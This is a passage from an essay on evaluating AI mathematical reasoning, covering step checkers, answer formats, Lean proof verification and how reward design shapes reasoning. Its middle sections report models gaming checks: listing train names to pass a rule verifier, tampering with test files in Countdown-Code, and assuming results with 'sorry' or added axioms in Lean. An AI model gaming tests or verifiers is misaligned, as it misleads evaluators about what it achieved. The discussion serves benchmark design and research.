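Another approach is to look for particular faults in the written solution. Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, did this with IneqMath, a benchmark of 200 olympiad-level inequality problems. About half of them ask for the best constant in an inequality, which is a number with an exact form. An example from their training set asks, in different letters, for the largest C such that, for all real x, y and z,

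$$\sqrt{x^2+(1-y)^2}+\sqrt{y^2+(1-z)^2}+\sqrt{z^2+(1-x)^2}\;\ge\;C .$$

A model can minimise the left-hand side numerically, get 2.12132, and recognise this as 3√2/2. That is the right answer, but the calculation doesn't prove that the sum never goes lower. A proof takes two lines. With s = x + y + z, Minkowski's inequality (a version of the fact that a straight line is the shortest path) shows that the sum is at least

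$$\sqrt{s^2+(3-s)^2}=\sqrt{2\left(s-\tfrac32\right)^2+\tfrac92}\;\ge\;\frac{3\sqrt2}{2}.$$

The sum reaches this value when x, y and z are all ½.

Sheng and colleagues use one language model to check the final answer and four more checks to look for faults in the steps: conclusions drawn from a few examples, logical gaps, arithmetic mistakes and unjustified numerical approximations. The approximation check flags a solution that replaces √2 with 1.414 if the replacement affects the derivation or the answer. It allows approximations used only for intuition or in a side remark, so it also depends on the role a technique plays. On solutions labelled by humans, 95% of its flags were correct and it found 98% of the faulty solutions.

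Across 29 models from 2025 or earlier, an average of 26.9% of solutions failed the approximation check and 85.0% had logical gaps. Grok 3 mini answered 71.5% of the problems correctly, but only 6.0% of its solutions passed every check. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones, but they show how far a final-answer score can diverge from a step-by-step score.

Such checks do not quite measure solution hacking. Ren and colleagues point out that a perfectly executed bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval around a root, contains no wrong step. They ran a general step checker on 226 correct solutions, and it passed 14.7% of the hacked ones and flagged 53.0% of the clean ones, often for small slips. IneqMath's approximation check would probably catch a bisection, because the argument relies on decimals. It would miss a formula recalled from memory, but the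 check for logical gaps might catch it.

Sheng and colleagues also tried having a single model judge everything at once, but its verdicts agreed poorly with the human labels. HorizonMath's compliance checker applies eight rules in one reading, so asking about each rule separately might make its verdicts more reliable.

### Whether training on answers teaches shortcuts

Ren and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that models behave like this because of how they are trained. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program rewards the attempts with the right answer, and training makes similar attempts more likely. If only the answer counts, guessing and checking is always better than giving up, and an answer found by search gets the same reward as a derived one.

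The clearest controlled test comes from logic. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name. The list contains no rule, but it gives every label correctly, much as a pasted decimal gives the right digits.

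Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the program that gave the rewards. One program checked answers against the labels on the original trains. The other renamed the trains first, so a real rule would still work but a list of names would not. The copy trained with the original names increasingly submitted answers that failed after renaming, while the other copy almost never did. In tests of existing models, shortcuts also became more common as the problems got harder, rising from 40 in the ten easier levels to 458 in the ten harder ones. The study did not test mathematics, where an answer that is a single constant has no names to change.

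In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on mathematics in two ways, rewarding either correct answers or reasoning that satisfied a marking scheme written for each problem. They then counted "Miracle Steps", in which a solution jumps to the correct result without a valid derivation. The model trained on answers produced 175, and the one trained on reasoning produced 50.

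The experiment shows that rewarding the reasoning leads to fewer such jumps than rewarding answers, but not that rewarding answers made the model worse than it was before training. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the benefit may come from the guidance of a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the marking schemes and judged the final solutions. They also suspect that the model had memorized many of the answers. When they made it answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for other flawed solutions.

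There is evidence on the other side. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers also improves reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts that are sound. Their training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem and divides by the spread σ. On average, the results are

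$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad\text{unsound: }-\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning. When another model judged the reasoning, a trained model produced solutions with both sound reasoning and a correct answer more often than its untrained original did.

The theorem concerns the average of all unsound attempts, however, and a reliable shortcut can be far better than that average. Suppose a model's attempts divide as follows:

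| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound derivation | 20% | 90% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 95% |
| Ordinary mistake | 70% | 5% |

The average attempt succeeds 31% of the time. Unsound attempts as a whole succeed 16% of the time, so α is much greater than β and the theorem applies. But the shortcut succeeds more often than the average attempt, so training reinforces it along with the sound derivations. Both sets of findings can therefore be right.

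The balance would be much worse for an unsolved constant checked only by its digits, because hardly any attempt would contain a complete derivation, while numerical integration would succeed almost every time. This makes it difficult to accept the remark in *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that matching answers in mathematics leaves "no loophole to exploit". The remark is more plausible for ordinary problems with short numerical answers, although Miracle Steps occur there too.

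Their experiment suggests that a faulty reward alone does not always teach a model to cheat. They gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the files that tested the solution, so a model could either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. Several others learned to cheat during reinforcement learning after first training on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and one of these models eventually cheated in 96% of its attempts. Shortcuts may likewise spread through the solutions developers use as training examples, because a filter that keeps every solution with a correct answer also keeps those that reached it by a shortcut.

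Adding a compliance checker to the reward would help only insofar as it catches the shortcuts, because training would reinforce any it missed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this situation mathematically and finds that the average reward can rise while true performance falls, and that even a complete record of the training may not reveal the decline. As a remedy, it proposes auditing some of the model's responses and using the resulting correctness labels.

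## Answer formats that need fewer bans

Builders can avoid many admissibility rules by asking for a kind of answer where anything that passes the check is what they wanted. They then have less reason to care how the model found it.

### Constructions that a program can check completely

GPT-5.4 Pro set its record on the Kakeya problem with the kind of numerical search that the rules forbid inside a closed-form answer. The answer to that problem is a list of heights for the 128 sliding triangles. Instead of writing out the list, the model submitted a program that works it out when the builders run it:

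1. The program takes five starting arrangements and improves each one by adjusting seven numbers.
2. It keeps the best arrangement and moves blocks of triangles, from 64 at a time down to one.
3. It tries each block slightly higher and slightly lower, and keeps a move if the estimated area shrinks. The moves get smaller, from 1/32 to 1/1024.

The program only estimates the area, using between 64 and 384 vertical slices. This does no harm because the validator doesn't use the estimates and computes the area of the final arrangement exactly. The new arrangement covers less area than AlphaEvolve's, regardless of how the model found it.

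The remaining shortcut is to use computing power instead of insight. Wang and colleagues want problems that resist numerical optimisation and naive search, but GPT-5.4 Pro's program is an ordinary local search with well-chosen starting points. In January 2026, Epoch AI similarly warned that an AI company could use a month of supercomputer time to run a search that a model had suggested for one of Epoch's own open problems. The result would still be new mathematics, but weaker evidence of mathematical ability.

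This format also limits what builders can ask. One HorizonMath problem asks for three 10-by-10 Latin squares, grids in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Laying any two of the squares over each other must produce all 100 pairs of symbols. A program can check three such squares instantly, but nobody knows whether they exist. If they don't, a model that proved this would get no credit. Epoch AI's Open Problems collection has the same weakness. *About FrontierMath* estimates that at least 10% of the collection's problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that the program could accept.

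### Answers that are hard to guess

The original FrontierMath problems have answers that their authors already know. Epoch AI called the problems "guessproof" when it introduced them in November 2024. The answers are large numbers or complicated objects, and a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing one without doing the mathematics. Reviewers also look for shortcuts before accepting a problem.

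Epoch AI does not ban any method of calculation, and models can use the Python tools described earlier while they work. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, they submit the answer as a Python function, which has 30 seconds to run. The answer can therefore be a calculation, as in HorizonMath, but there is no compliance checker because the problem asks only for the value. If the answer is a 40-digit whole number, a model can correctly solve the problem by computing a numerical integral with an error below one half and rounding the result.

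Preventing shortcuts depends instead on the choice of problem. Anyone can compute I₀ from its definition, whereas a FrontierMath author has to choose a quantity that solvers can't obtain without the intended insight. Authors sometimes misjudge this. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that models found valid solutions to two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes another problem where GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have avoided much of the intended work by finding a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about.

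The 1% limit covers blind guesses but not calculations like these. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls such measures "only partial defenses", because nobody checks whether the model reached the answer for the right reasons.

Hard-to-guess answers may also make mistakes in the answer key harder to notice, since a wrong 40-digit number looks as plausible as the right one. In 2024, second reviews of a sample of problems found errors in about 1 in 20. By June 2026, Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

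This format works only for problems that somebody has already solved, and only while the answers stay secret. Epoch AI has published 12 of the 338 remaining problems. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so outsiders might suspect that its models have an advantage on that part. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no sign of such an advantage in one test. It solved 5 of the 28 hardest-tier problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that OpenAI could not see.

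### Private verifiers

Unsolved problems have no known answers to keep secret, so Epoch AI keeps the checking programs for its Open Problems collection private and sells access to them. OpenAI was the only buyer when the full collection launched in July 2026. Epoch AI gives models Python, a command line and web search, and runs each model four times on each problem.

Keeping the tests private adds little protection when the verifier checks a single object completely, as in the Kakeya problem, but it matters more when the verifier can test only a sample. For example, some problems ask for a method that works for every whole number n, and the verifier tries it on particular values that are too large for brute-force search. The model should not know those values in advance, as with HorizonMath's function problems.

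Epoch AI accepts verifiers that give "strong numerical evidence" without a full proof. For example, a program that quickly factors certain very large numbers would almost certainly contain a new idea, although a few successes would not prove that it always works.

The disadvantage of a private verifier is that outsiders can't check it for faults. Epoch AI tests its verifiers on related problems with known solutions, but these tests don't catch every fault. In July 2026 it removed two problems because their verifiers might have missed correct solutions.

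### Proofs that a program checks

*FrontierMath Erdős* allows a model to do any amount of calculation but gives no credit for numerical evidence. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom selected from his catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each is stated in Lean, and the model has to prove either the statement or its negation. This format also solves the difficulty with the Latin squares, because a proof that something does not exist counts as a solution.

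A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, decides whether a proof counts. It enforces three main conditions:

- **The statement must be the original one.** The theorem must match Epoch AI's copy exactly, and so must every definition it depends on. A model cannot redefine a term to make the conjecture easy.
- **The proof may assume nothing extra.** Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an unfinished proof run. Comparator treats it as an additional assumption and rejects the proof. For the same reason it rejects `native_decide`, a command that settles a claim by running compiled code.
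- **Lean's kernel must accept every step.** The kernel is the small core program that checks the logic. Comparator runs the whole proof through it again and ignores any result from the model's own copy of Lean.

These conditions are also bans, but a program can enforce them without judging whether a coefficient looks suspicious. Builders and readers still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment where Comparator runs the submitted code.

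They also have to trust that the Lean statement matches the mathematician's question, because Comparator can confirm only that a model proved the statement. Fifty of the 68 statements come from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that they may contain errors and says that Epoch AI is looking for more expert reviewers.

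Even a careful translation can settle the wrong question if the original is ambiguous. Part of Erdős problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which mathematicians can define in several ways. In an earlier project, an AI agent disproved the claim for one definition and proved it for another, but the claim remains open for a third.

Formal proofs can also be very long. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because the argument relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library did not contain. A low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of writing a proof in Lean rather than of finding the argument. In the first results, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures on a budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6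 Astra resolved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

Requiring a Lean proof for HorizonMath's closed-form problems would make some of the rules unnecessary. A truncated series, a stored decimal or a fitted formula is not equal to the target, so no valid proof of equality exists. But restatements would still pass, because they are true. A model could prove that the central binomial sum S₅ equals ½F by matching the two series term by term, and it could also prove the circular identities for Euler's constant. Somebody would still have to decide whether a proved equation answers the question.

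*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids this difficulty by asking only yes-or-no questions. For example, one Erdős problem asks for the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. A missing closed form has no such short list of possible answers. Wang and colleagues suggest adding Lean to HorizonMath for new problems that ask for a proof, but not for the existing closed-form problems.

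### Formulas that come with the question

Another way to prevent restatements is to supply the formula and ask only for the proof. Shalyt, Kalisch and colleagues (2026), in *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI*, did this with ten problems about famous constants. They had proofs for eight, which they kept encrypted for a short initial period so that nobody could look them up. The other two were open conjectures.

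The first problem is to prove that

$$a_0+\cfrac{b_1}{a_1+\cfrac{b_2}{a_2+\cfrac{b_3}{a_3+\cdots}}}=\frac{6}{3-\pi},$$

where aₙ = −220n³ − 484n² − 301n − 42 and bₙ = 4n²(2n + 1)²(5n − 4)(5n + 6). Stopping after b₁, b₂ and b₃ gives −42.378, −42.37505 and −42.3750800. The right-hand side is −42.3750798. Each further level adds about two digits, so anyone can confirm the formula to hundreds of digits. That earns no credit, because the question already gives the formula.

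The remaining shortcut is to present evidence as if it were a proof. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 228 submissions, which contained 4,802 pages of written proofs and more than a million lines of code. Mathematicians graded 137 submissions on the eight problems with known proofs. They judged 54 of the written proofs correct and 30 partly correct, and found major issues in 53. When the accompanying code relied on numerical checks, 6% of the written proofs were correct, compared with 52% for symbolic calculation and 38% for formal verification.

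Lean did not prevent shortcuts here, because entrants could write their own theorem statements. Two of four Lean submissions that the graders examined for one of the conjectures did not state the theorem in question. Others assumed what they needed with `sorry` or an added axiom. The graders judged none of the code in those submissions correct, compared with 58% in the other Lean submissions. Comparator would have caught both faults automatically if the organisers had supplied the statements.

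Grading written proofs takes a lot of expert time, so Sorani and colleagues tested whether AI could do it. They gave three models summaries of each submission and the results of running its code. With this help, the models accepted fewer flawed proofs (4.9% of all verdicts, down from 7.1%) but marked down more of the correct ones (35.8%, up from 28.4%). The human verdicts used for comparison are imperfect, since one person graded each part. HorizonMath's compliance checker may make the same kinds of errors as the models.

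Supplying the formula also means the benchmark no longer tests whether a model can find one. Shalyt and colleagues had already found the formulas, mostly by computer search.

### What strict bans would exclude

Numerical experiment is a normal way to find formulas. Proving them can take much longer, or fall to different people. One of the Ramanujan Challenge's conjectures states that a certain integral equals 4π²/85. The integral comes from the knot 7₂, the same knot that DeepSeek V4 Pro failed on. John Campbell contributed the problem, and the formula was found empirically, without a proof. An entrant has since proved it in Lean, so the 85 is exact, although it might look like a fitted coefficient.

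The best-known example is the 1995 series for π that came from PSLQ, called the BBP formula after David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe:

$$\pi=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac1{16^k}\left(\frac4{8k+1}-\frac2{8k+4}-\frac1{8k+5}-\frac1{8k+6}\right).$$

The search produced the coefficients 4, −2, −1 and −1, and a short proof by calculus followed. The formula is useful because of its powers of 16. To get the base-16 digits of π from position d onwards, one multiplies the series by 16ᵈ and discards the whole-number part of each term, which computers can do quickly even when d is very large.

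HorizonMath allows this kind of search. A prompt that banned numerical search would be a poor choice for a benchmark of discovery. But HorizonMath's rules would reject a formula like BBP because it is an infinite series. Such a series for a constant with no known closed form could be more useful than many closed forms.

Wang and colleagues reduce the need for bans by leaving out classes of problems that standard algorithms can solve. Besides PSLQ and symbolic integration, they name gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps, and the Remez algorithm, which finds the best polynomial approximation to a function. If PSLQ fails with the obvious constants, a model that succeeds with it must have chosen better constants. But excluding these problems works only if the benchmark's builders have tried the standard methods hard enough, and a fairly simple search broke the Kakeya record.

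Wang and colleagues also propose accepting simplifications that are not exact closed forms. In physics especially, they note, the goal may be an expression that is easier to compute. The seven-dimensional box integral, which is so expensive for ordinary quadrature, is a good example. The average distance also equals

$$\frac1{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^\infty\left[1-\left(\frac{\sqrt\pi\,\operatorname{erf}(u)}{2u}\right)^{7}\right]\frac{du}{u^2},$$

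where erf is the error function from statistics. To derive this, one writes the distance √s as an integral of 1 − e^(−su²), which splits into a separate factor for each coordinate. A few hundred evaluations should now be enough for twenty digits. For anyone who needs the number, that is most of the benefit of a closed form. Under the current rules it counts for nothing, and the prompt for I₀ explicitly excludes "an equivalent transformed integral".

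To accept such answers, the builders would need a way to measure simplicity. They could time each submission against the best published method, which would turn the task into a bound-improvement problem like Kakeya. This would work for functions such as the boson integral, but not for a single constant, because no program is faster than one that prints stored digits.
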